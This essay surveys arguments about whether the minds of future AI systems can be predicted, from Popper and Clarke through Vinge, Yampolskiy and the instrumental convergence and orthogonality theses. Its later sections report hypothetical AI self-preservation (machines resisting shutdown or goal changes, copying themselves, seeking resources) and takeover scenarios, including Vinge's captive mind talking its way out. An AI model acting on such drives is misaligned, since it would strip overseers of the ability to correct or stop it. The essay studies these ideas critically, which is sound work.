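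The idea behind a machine can come long before the machine itself, though. In the nineteenth century the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer made of cogs and gears. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke blamed Babbage's failure to complete it on the inadequate precision engineering of the time. Electronic computers followed the principles Babbage had set out a century earlier. He had foreseen how they would operate but not how fast they would be, the opposite of what Moravec's and Kurzweil's critics would expect.

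The argument also assumes that a forecaster can learn about the machine's character only from the method used to build it. Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain would be an exception, because a forecaster could study people instead. Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts of machines whose design is not copied from the brain.

### What one can predict about a discovery

Some critics think Popper's argument proves less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the key premise is true by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but don't know now, so nobody can know any of it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells students they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that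 the exam contains any such questions.

The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have a proof from logic alone. It matters less in practice, because many past discoveries were unexpected, and the article accepts that many future ones probably will be too. But a generalisation from experience can have exceptions, and a forecaster may reasonably look for them.

Popper's short defence also does not distinguish clearly enough between knowing and anticipating. Nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow, but people can anticipate things they do not know. A forecaster can give a method a 30 per cent chance of working without knowing, or claiming to know, whether it will work.

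In *The problem of future knowledge*, the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012) defended a more careful version of Popper's view. He saw no difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, but thought it was hard to predict what it will consist of. He was confident that future science would predict and control nature better than ours does, and that nobody could say how. He described a trade-off in which more detailed estimates are less secure. Someone who estimates that a tree is about 25 feet high can be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, predicting that machines would one day hold conversations was always safer than predicting how they would do it.

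The easiest thing to predict about an invention is often that it will exist. Mises Wire notes that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They could do this because they knew what it would be for.

Predicting when a discovery will come is harder, but sometimes possible. MacIntyre cited Turing's 1936 theorem about computation as something nobody could have predicted. Yet Church reached an equivalent result the same year by a different route, because the mathematician David Hilbert had posed the question publicly in 1928 and several people were working on it. Someone following the field might well have expected an answer within ten years. Russell and Norvig could forecast chess programs' ratings without knowing which improvements would raise them, because many small improvements had already produced a steady trend, which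 a single large discovery does not have.

The effects of a discovery may depend very little on its content. A doctor in 1900 could have listed many consequences of a drug that cured bacterial infections without knowing anything about penicillin. Likewise, an economist can ask what would happen to wages if machines did office work cheaply, without knowing how the machines work. The argument therefore has much less force against forecasts of machines' performance and its effects than against forecasts of their cognitive character, which are about the content of the discovery.

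MacIntyre, discussing separately why people cannot predict their own undecided choices, noted that a choice can be predictable under one description but not another. If identical twins always make the same move in the same chess position, a twin told only that his brother faced this position yesterday can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother" but not that he will move the knight. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to describe a future machine as "whatever turns out to predict text best" and reason about what predicting text well would require, without knowing what the machine's program will look like.

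Partial descriptions like this one can include some facts about character. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore do not establish the strong form of scepticism, the view that nobody can know anything about how a future machine will think. They support the weak form quite well, since a forecaster without the method is most likely to get the details of character wrong.

### Clarke's expected and unexpected inventions

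Clarke collected failed predictions and sorted them by cause. In a "failure of nerve", forecasters have all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a "failure of imagination", forecasters reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within fifty years of his death, astronomers were determining it with the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours.

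Clarke thought failures of imagination were less blameworthy, because nobody in Comte's position could have imagined the spectroscope. He concluded from such cases that breakthroughs "can never be anticipated". Popper reached a similar view through logic.

One of Clarke's main cases is weaker than he thought. The physicist Ernest Rutherford ridiculed the idea of harnessing the energy in atoms, and died in 1937, five years before the first nuclear chain reaction. Clarke wrote that no scientist could have predicted a device for producing one before the discovery of uranium fission. But the physicist Leo Szilard had applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before that discovery. He reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply and release energy on a large scale. He didn't know which element would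 do this, and some of his candidates were wrong, but he could work out important consequences from the property it would need to have.

Clarke also divided inventions into the expected and the unexpected. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* points out that he sorted them by asking whether a great thinker of the past would be baffled by each one, not by searching old books for early mentions. He thought that Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would have understood a helicopter or a diesel engine once they got over their surprise at the workmanship. But he thought they could not have understood a television set, a nuclear reactor or an electronic computer, because they lacked the concepts needed to understand the parts.

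Machine minds fall on both sides of this division, because people had expected thinking machines for centuries but had no idea what would be inside them. *Welcome to the Future*, a review of old predictions that found 39 per cent of Clarke's own to be accurate, reproduces the expected list, which includes robots and artificial life along with telephones, spaceships and communication with the dead. Clarke counted the electronic computer, on which any artificial mind would run, among the machines that would have baffled earlier thinkers.

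The Technium suggests that this is because an invention is easier to expect when it is analogous to something people can already picture, as a car is to a horse-drawn carriage. The obvious analogy for a thinking machine is a person, which makes it easy to imagine that such machines will exist. The analogy also encourages people to assume that the machines' minds will be like ours, though it is no evidence of that.

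### What a forecaster could have said in 1990

Large language models are a good test of these arguments, because several of the ideas behind them are old. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the American mathematician Claude Shannon generated imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one. The results read smoothly for a few words at a time but meant nothing. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he measured how well people predict text. One reader, guessing a passage letter by letter, got 69 per cent of the characters right on the first try.

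Shannon measured predictability in bits per character. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. He estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a person who had seen the previous hundred characters. Anyone building a prediction program could then compare its performance with a person's.

It also supports the inference that a machine able to predict all kinds of text as well as an educated person would need much of what that person knows. Predicting the next word after "seven times eight is" takes arithmetic, and after "the capital of Peru is" it takes geography. The inference is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, and a forecaster could have made it in 1990 or even in 1951.

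By 1990 researchers could build such a machine, at least on a tiny scale. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used backpropagation to train a network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, drawn from a vocabulary of 29. He gave the network no information about grammar or meaning, but when he examined its internal activity, he found that it had separated nouns from verbs, and living things from objects. The same year, researchers at IBM published a method of translating French into English using statistics from existing translations.

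The forecaster could also have projected computing power. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A 10-MIPS computer, which Moravec thought typical of AI research around 1990, does about 3 × 10^14 instructions in a year. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that computer would have needed about a billion years to train GPT-3. Cutting this to one year takes thirty doublings in speed, so at Moravec's later rate of one doubling a year, a single machine could have done it by 2020. OpenAI actually used thousands of processors at once. But nobody in 1990 knew that 3 × 10^23 FLOP was the amount of computation to aim for.

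From these materials, a forecaster could have defended a surprisingly good prediction about the cognitive character of machines about thirty years ahead: a large enough network, trained to predict enough text, would learn grammar and many facts without anyone programming them in. The forecaster could have added that the network might produce fluent text whether or not it was true, as Shannon's word-by-word imitations did, because training would reward likely words rather than true ones.

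Several things were missing in 1990, including the text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, much of them from the web, and Tim Berners-Lee was still building the first website in 1990. There was also no network design that could make use of so much text. Networks like Elman's read one word at a time and tend to lose track of what came much earlier. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, explained that this happens because the error signal usually fades as backpropagation carries it back through many steps. A forecaster in 1990 therefore lacked a clear statement of the problem as well as its solution. This is a fair example of Rescher's claim that nobody can foresee even the questions that future scientists will ask.

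*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, the solution that made today's language models possible. A transformer compares each word directly with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the information they carry, so that information doesn't have to be preserved through a long chain of steps. Weighted averages were not new, and a neural network researcher in 1990 could have understood the design in an afternoon. In MacIntyre's terms, the transformer added to existing concepts and was closer to the flying machine than to the wheel. His argument therefore doesn't explain why nobody described it in 1990.

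Most importantly, nobody had shown that prediction would keep improving as networks grew, or that a network trained only to predict text would pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, as GPT-3 did. Elman's experiment used only 29 words and could not settle either question. Many linguists followed Noam Chomsky in thinking that word statistics reveal little about grammar, and other researchers had plausible programmes. Douglas Lenat's team, for example, had been entering common-sense facts into Cyc by hand since 1984. A forecaster could reasonably have spread the odds across these approaches and given text prediction 10 per cent, which might even have seemed generous.

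Hindsight makes the right ingredients stand out from the wrong ones, so the prediction looks easier now than it was. But a forecast of 10 per cent would still have been useful, because it would have given people a reason to watch what happened as the networks grew. Ruling the method out would have been a mistake like Comte's about the stars, because nobody could yet run the experiment that could decide the matter.

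## The view that minds smarter than ours cannot be predicted

Unlike the obstacle Popper described, the one described by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge would remain even after somebody had the missing idea. In his view, people could build a machine much smarter than themselves and still be unable to foresee what would follow.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, people might connect themselves very closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mostly on the hardware trend in Moravec's *Mind Children*. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed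 out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the forecast cannot be called too early until 2030 is over.

Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Vinge expected the hardware to come first. He thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably appear only when computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He said he might be wrong if, as a few researchers suspected, single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the computers of the early 1990s ten billion times short of a brain. In that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per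 dollar instead kept growing quickly.

To describe what would happen after the first superhuman machine, Vinge quoted the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge supported this by comparing human thought with evolution. Natural selection tests each change in the real world, over generations, while people can test changes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still, he argued, would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

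He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge could coherently predict when such a point would come while declining to predict what lay beyond it. An engineer can work out when a reservoir will overflow without knowing which houses the water will reach. But Vinge had fairly thin evidence that nobody could see past the point. He relied on the comparison with animals and on the experience of science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. Their difficulty shows that the task is hard for novelists, who need enough detail to fill a book, but a forecaster can be useful with much less.

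### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human's that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand geometry. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

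In his account, even weak superhumanity is dangerous. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, a minute or two for the captors, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would get them to open the door. The captors would not know in advance what the advice would be, but they would understand the prisoner's wish to get out and, given enough time, could follow the reasoning.

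Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, was about the weak kind. Kevin Kelly reports the same habit in The Technium's *What Will Big Brains Do?* He found that even AI experts, when asked to describe a mind smarter than a human's, usually say that it would think faster and then have nothing to add.

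The dog example is a good argument against Kurzweil and Moravec if we read them as saying that speed alone produces intelligence, though both also required a program. It supports unpredictability only if a superhuman mind would surpass ours by roughly as much as ours surpasses a dog's, and the example gives no reason to believe that.

Vinge himself went on to describe strongly superhuman minds in some detail. He expected them to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech allows. They would copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self would grow or shrink to suit the problem. These are forecasts about the character of such minds, and he reached them by thinking about computer networks, which did not require superhuman intelligence.

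### The exchange of 1998

By 1995 Vinge had strengthened his claim. In a *Wired* interview recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity. Three years later, Hanson gathered responses in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week discussion followed on a mailing list.

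Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, complained that people were using the word "Singularity" for three different claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that somebody would create superintelligence, and that nobody could predict what came next. The third could be false even if the first two were true. He called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that we not only lack knowledge of the world after the Singularity but cannot get it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not predict the effects of their actions.

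Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several superintelligences competed, forecasters could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought forecasters could learn a great deal from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, because it would have the power to rearrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, work out what world would best satisfy each, and expect history to settle into one of those worlds.

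This last argument assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine their values. Bostrom thought they would unless they made a serious mistake. That is a large assumption if the machine acquires its aims through training, as Turing's child machine was meant to, rather than having them written into its program. Still, if the assumption holds, his method is a sensible way to forecast, and it doesn't require the forecaster to be as clever as the machine.

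Michael Nielsen, a physicist, pointed out that an event is unpredictable only if we have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another. We can at least exclude some outcomes, since a superintelligence will presumably be unable to send signals faster than light. Nielsen's other example was the no-cloning theorem of 1982, which says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists derived the theorem from facts known since the 1920s, and it limits every future machine, including those with designs nobody can imagine.

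Hanson disputed a comparison Vinge had made elsewhere, between people trying to understand superhuman minds and goldfish trying to understand people. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked and that each can understand only those at or below its own level. Hanson thought that understanding depended much more on whether a creature could think abstractly. Goldfish fail to understand us because they apparently can't, whereas people have language, general reasoning, and sciences of mind that already describe many possible kinds of mind. He concluded that we can understand the general nature of minds much more capable than ours. He thought the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, but saw no point beyond which prediction is impossible.

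Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, thought the comparison failed even for insects. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it flies away from large animals, which works well enough when a child chases it with a net. It correctly anticipates the small part of human behaviour that matters to it. People could likewise predict the parts of a greater mind's behaviour that they can describe.

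Another commenter, Damien Sullivan, went further than Hanson. He doubted that a greater mind could have any thought that an open-minded person could not eventually understand, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a machine can. But someone doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would take about 25,000 years to reproduce a single short word from LLaMa-3.1-405B, and would still not know why the model produced it.

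Hanson's argument also has a gap. He admitted that understanding the best future minds might take concepts nobody has yet developed, but saw no reason why someone couldn't explain them to us. That may well be true, but a forecaster needs the concepts before anyone can explain them. Hanson answered the goldfish comparison by showing that a greater mind need not be permanently beyond our understanding, but he did not show that we can describe one in advance.

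### Vinge's reply

Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could be as intelligent as a human, but he noticed that this group mostly objected to unknowability. He restated his position as two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years, and the second was that such intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He also explained that he had in mind a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

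Although he is best known for saying that nobody could forecast how superhuman minds would think, he had come to find Hanson's picture more plausible over the previous five or ten years. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the conscious part uses the results. A superhuman mind might be arranged similarly, with a decision-maker at the top no deeper than a person and an enormous unconscious organisation underneath. From outside, it would look like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

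Vinge also suggested watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic software engineering, he would bet on expensive failures and no Singularity. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, the Singularity was likely on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms of animals. He was right about the general direction, since neural networks replaced hand-written rules in much of AI. But his forecast was about machines that come before the Singularity, so it doesn't count against the view that minds smarter than ours can't be predicted.

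Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He thought they still disagreed about timing, since almost everyone would agree that our descendants in a billion years are hard to imagine, but Vinge was saying that a comparable change would take a few years. In a message that Hanson (1998) passed on to the list in *Singularity*, Vinge guessed that the change would be about as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or possibly a goldfish and a human. But Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, reports that Vinge still called the far side of the Singularity unknowable in a later talk.

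The dispute was hard to settle partly because the participants meant different things by predicting a smarter mind. Predicting one could mean foreseeing which particular actions it will take, foreseeing what it will pursue and how it will think, or imagining what it is like to be one.

Bostrom granted that even if we knew a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure, we might have no idea what the pleasure would feel like. But this limit has little to do with forecasting, or even with superior intelligence. In 1974 the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Biologists can nevertheless predict where bats will roost, what they will hunt and how they will find it in the dark.

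### Predicting the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, was among the commenters in 1998, when he thought that almost none of our assumptions would survive the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2007) treated Vinge's view as one of several schools of thought and named it the "Event Horizon" thesis, after the boundary of a black hole. In 2008 he explained how someone could make predictions about a smarter agent without knowing what it would do.

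In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined watching Kasparov play chess against a weaker player, "Mr. G", when both are much better than he is. He can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change his predictions about moves, but it does lead him to expect the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

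Chess ratings put numbers on this. The rating system that Arpad Elo devised turns the difference between two players' ratings, d, into an expected score for the stronger player:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a 400-point advantage, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The table's last column shows how uncertain the winner is, in Shannon's bits, ignoring draws.

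| Rating advantage | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A greater advantage makes the result easier to predict, but not the moves, apart from obvious ones such as taking back a piece. A weak player who could always tell in time which move Kasparov would make could play it and be as strong as Kasparov.

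This shows that we can predict some things about an agent smarter than ourselves. But the forecast depends on several things that may be missing in other cases, including knowledge of the player's goal and a record of past games. If the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose, a forecast of 0.91 is badly wrong, and a spectator may not find out until late in the game. The record matters because Elo's formula only summarises results against other rated players. The first superintelligence would have no such record against opponents of its own strength, and its goal might be uncertain.

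Chess also has a small, complete set of rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't upset the board. Most situations outside chess have no complete list of possible moves. A superintelligence trying to persuade someone, for example, would be working with human psychology, which is complicated and only partly understood. People who knew its goal could still expect it to succeed, but they would be much less sure of the side effects, which might matter more to them than the goal.

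### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the difficulty of predicting moves into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability "to precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. His proof is short:

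1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from making the same decisions to being as smart is doubtful. A clerk who has read a judge's draft rulings can predict every one of them without becoming as good a lawyer as the judge. Engineers could also predict a machine's answers by running a second copy on the same inputs. A second Deep Blue, given the same position and the same time, would usually have chosen the same move as the first. To exclude such cases, the proof has to be limited to people who predict by their own reasoning alone.

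With that restriction, the conclusion is probably true but modest. A person who cannot predict every decision may still be able to predict most of them. The proof applies equally to a student trying to predict a brilliant teacher, and students know a great deal about their teachers. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance with statistical methods, and that they may be able to predict overall outcomes.

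He suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the predictor's beliefs, and proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. This may be roughly right for moves, but the chess table shows the reverse for results, since the winner becomes less surprising as the gap grows.

Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. A programmer who does not know which moves a chess program will make can still guarantee that they will all be legal. It is much harder to say whether anyone can give a comparable guarantee for a machine that acts in the open world, and the proof does not help answer that question.

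### Limits from the theory of computation

Yampolskiy also appeals to older results about programs in general. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Any such procedure would be wrong about a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever".

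Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program does. Suppose an inspector had a procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". The inspector could take any program, hide its output, and add a last line that prints "attack". The altered program would print the word exactly when the original stops. The procedure could therefore also tell whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

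Like Church's result about arithmetic, these theorems rule out only a procedure that is always right, and they allow complete certainty about many particular programs. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always produces a sorted list without running it once. Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian as saying that Turing and Church showed it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it, which is too strong as a claim about individual algorithms. An engineer who wants a predictable machine can choose a design whose behavior can be proved in advance, although nobody knows how to do this for a mind.

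Turing's and Rice's theorems also concern programs with unlimited time. The inspector can find out whether a program will print "attack" in its first hour by running a copy for an hour with the same inputs. For a machine that acts in the world, nobody has those inputs beforehand, because they include whatever people and nature will do in that hour. This is a serious limit on prediction, but it would be the same for a stupid machine, and neither theorem involves intelligence.

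Speed is a more practical problem. The British physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. If a machine mind is like this, its makers can predict it only with a computer at least as fast as the one it runs on.

Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) includes an essay with an argument that processes no shortcut can predict are common, because there are fewer shortcuts than processes. A similar count applies to strings of binary digits. There are 2^n strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a description, and most have no pattern to exploit. But a machine built for a purpose is not a random sample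 from all possible processes, and its regularities make it useful.

The same essay argues that if you could predict your own actions, you could deliberately do something else. This resembles Turing's proof and Popper's argument about self-prediction. The argument limits predictions that the machine learns of and has some reason to defy. It does not prevent an outsider from making a prediction and keeping it secret.

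Even an irreducible process can be predictable in outline. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy also cites, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata whose individual cells can be predicted only by running every step follow simpler rules when viewed in large blocks. Nobody has shown whether minds have a comparable large-scale description, though people successfully predict one another's behavior without knowing anything about neurons.

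### Goals and ways of thinking

These proofs do not show that we cannot foresee how a smarter machine will think or what it will pursue. Yampolskiy's definition assumes we already know the machine's ultimate goals, and the theorems about programs apply equally to a superintelligence and a payroll system.

Deep Blue is evidence against the general claim. It played chess better than anyone who built it, so its builders could not foresee its moves, but they knew exactly how it chose them. It searched through possible continuations and scored the positions it reached. Its builders could also work out in advance what weaknesses such a program would have. Even a moderately good player can understand the horizon effect, in which a program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead tends to make pointless delaying moves when it is about to lose something, because they push the loss just beyond the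 point where its search ends.

Biologists do not fully understand how a honeybee's brain works, even though they are smarter than bees. How well people understand a mind depends on what they know about its design and how complicated it is. Greater intelligence probably makes a mind more complicated, but does not by itself make it hard to understand. If a future machine's way of thinking depends on undiscovered principles, forecasters face Popper's problem even if the machine is not very intelligent.

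Vinge could answer that chess is too narrow an example. His best argument against predicting a machine's character would be that a machine able to redesign itself would not keep the design people understood. The makers of the first machine might know its methods well, but if each machine designs the next, by the tenth people may know only that each new machine was the kind of successor its predecessor preferred. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the machines design their successors, which is why Hanson thought the dispute came down to timing.

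A machine's goals might last longer than its methods, because a machine with a goal has a reason to build successors that share it. A forecaster who knew the first machine's goals could therefore still predict something about its later successors. Without that knowledge, the forecaster would have to look for traits that are useful whatever a machine's goals are. Yampolskiy is pessimistic about predicting particular actions, but he believes that such traits exist and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will come to share them.

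## The view that some traits of any intelligent machine can be derived in advance

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more time, money and computing power. A machine that plans well therefore has a reason to seek these things, whatever its makers built it to do. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom based a method of forecasting on this observation. People usually call the idea instrumental convergence, because it implies that machines with different goals will converge on the same means, or instruments. If the argument works, a forecaster can know some of a machine's cognitive traits without knowing its design or goal.

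### One machine with two unlike goals

Suppose a company owns a machine that can make plans, earn money online, and hire people and equipment. In one version, the machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and in the other it is to rescue as many seabirds as possible from oil spills. The first calculates a trillion digits a year, the second rescues 1,000 birds a year, and doubling the budget doubles either rate. The table shows what each would achieve in ten years.

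| What happens | Digits of pi | Birds rescued |
|---|---|---|
| The company switches the machine off after a year | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| The company gives it a different goal after a year | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| The machine keeps its goal and runs for ten years | 10 trillion | 10,000 |
| It does so with twice the budget | 20 trillion | 20,000 |

Both versions would rank these outcomes in the same order, though neither fears death or loves money. Each has a reason to keep running, get a bigger budget and stop people from changing its goal.

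These reasons have limits. If the company offered to replace the bird machine with a better one that had the same goal, the machine would have a reason to accept. The two versions would also spend their money differently, one on processors and the other on boats. A forecaster could predict that both would seek resources, but would need to know their goals to predict how each would use them.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected advanced machines to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He also expected them to express their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a numerical score for the machine to maximise. He called these tendencies "drives" and said that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His main example was a chess robot. Unless its designers took precautions, it would resist being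 switched off and break into other computers to copy itself, since both would help it win more games. In a talk with the same title (2009), he made the bolder claim that almost every sufficiently powerful system will converge on one particular architecture as it learns and improves itself.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. An instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it would help across a wide range of final goals and situations. His list of convergent goals resembles Omohundro's: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

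Some final goals are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a machine that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and built a mathematical model in which an agent can move resources between regions of an imaginary world. In the model, an agent that cares nothing about a region will still take resources from it if they are useful elsewhere.

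In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result about how many goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If its goal assigns each of the ten outcomes a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so nine goals in ten favour staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the figure is 99 in 100. But designers do not pick goals at random, and the theorem concerns the best possible way to pursue a goal, which a trained machine may not have found.

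### Why intelligence does not reveal a machine's goal

Bostrom's paper also contains the orthogonality thesis, which is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, a possible mind could lie almost anywhere on the graph.

Chess programs illustrate the thesis. If Deep Blue's engineers had reversed the scores it gave to positions, the same search on the same hardware would have looked just as skillfully for ways to lose.

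*Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version in three steps. The first is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The second is that if people can build machines of human-level intelligence, they can build them with a very broad range of goals. The third extends this claim to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines.

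Some philosophers would reject the thesis because they believe there are moral truths and anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. If they are right, sufficiently intelligent machines would all come to have moral goals. Moral truths alone would not ensure this, since a machine might know that something was wrong and still not care. Similarly, Deep Blue with reversed scores would have had all the information it needed to win, but would have chosen losing moves.

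The chess example is less convincing for language models. Deep Blue's goal was in a separate part of the program, which its engineers could rewrite. A trained network has no such part, and its knowledge and aims develop together. Orthogonality may therefore be true of possible machines while the machines people train have a much narrower range of goals.

If intelligence and goals can vary separately, as the thesis holds, forecasters can infer little about what a machine will ultimately want from how intelligent it is. They can't conclude, for example, that a very intelligent machine will be kind or curious just because the wisest people they know are.

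Bostrom suggested three other sources of evidence. If designers can reliably give a machine the goal they choose, a forecaster can study the designers, as Bostrom had told Vinge in 1998. If engineers copy a human brain, the machine may inherit human motives. If neither is true, a forecaster can still ask what intermediate steps would help achieve most goals. Convergence on those steps makes some of a machine's behaviour easier to predict, even though orthogonality makes its final goals harder to predict.

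### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on both theses in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they do not claim to know when or how. They call predictable outcomes easy calls and unpredictable details hard calls. For example, it is safe to predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, or that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing the winning numbers.

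Yudkowsky and Soares think a trained machine's goals are hard to predict, and they compare training with evolution. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for energy-rich food. Observers who knew this might have guessed that people's favourite food would be bear fat with honey and salt. Instead, people like ice cream, which they eat frozen, and sweeten drinks with sucralose, which gives them almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to shape a machine's goals in a similarly indirect way, with strange results once the machine has new options. They think it is easy to predict, however, that few of the resulting goals would be best served by leaving people alive and in control of the world's resources.

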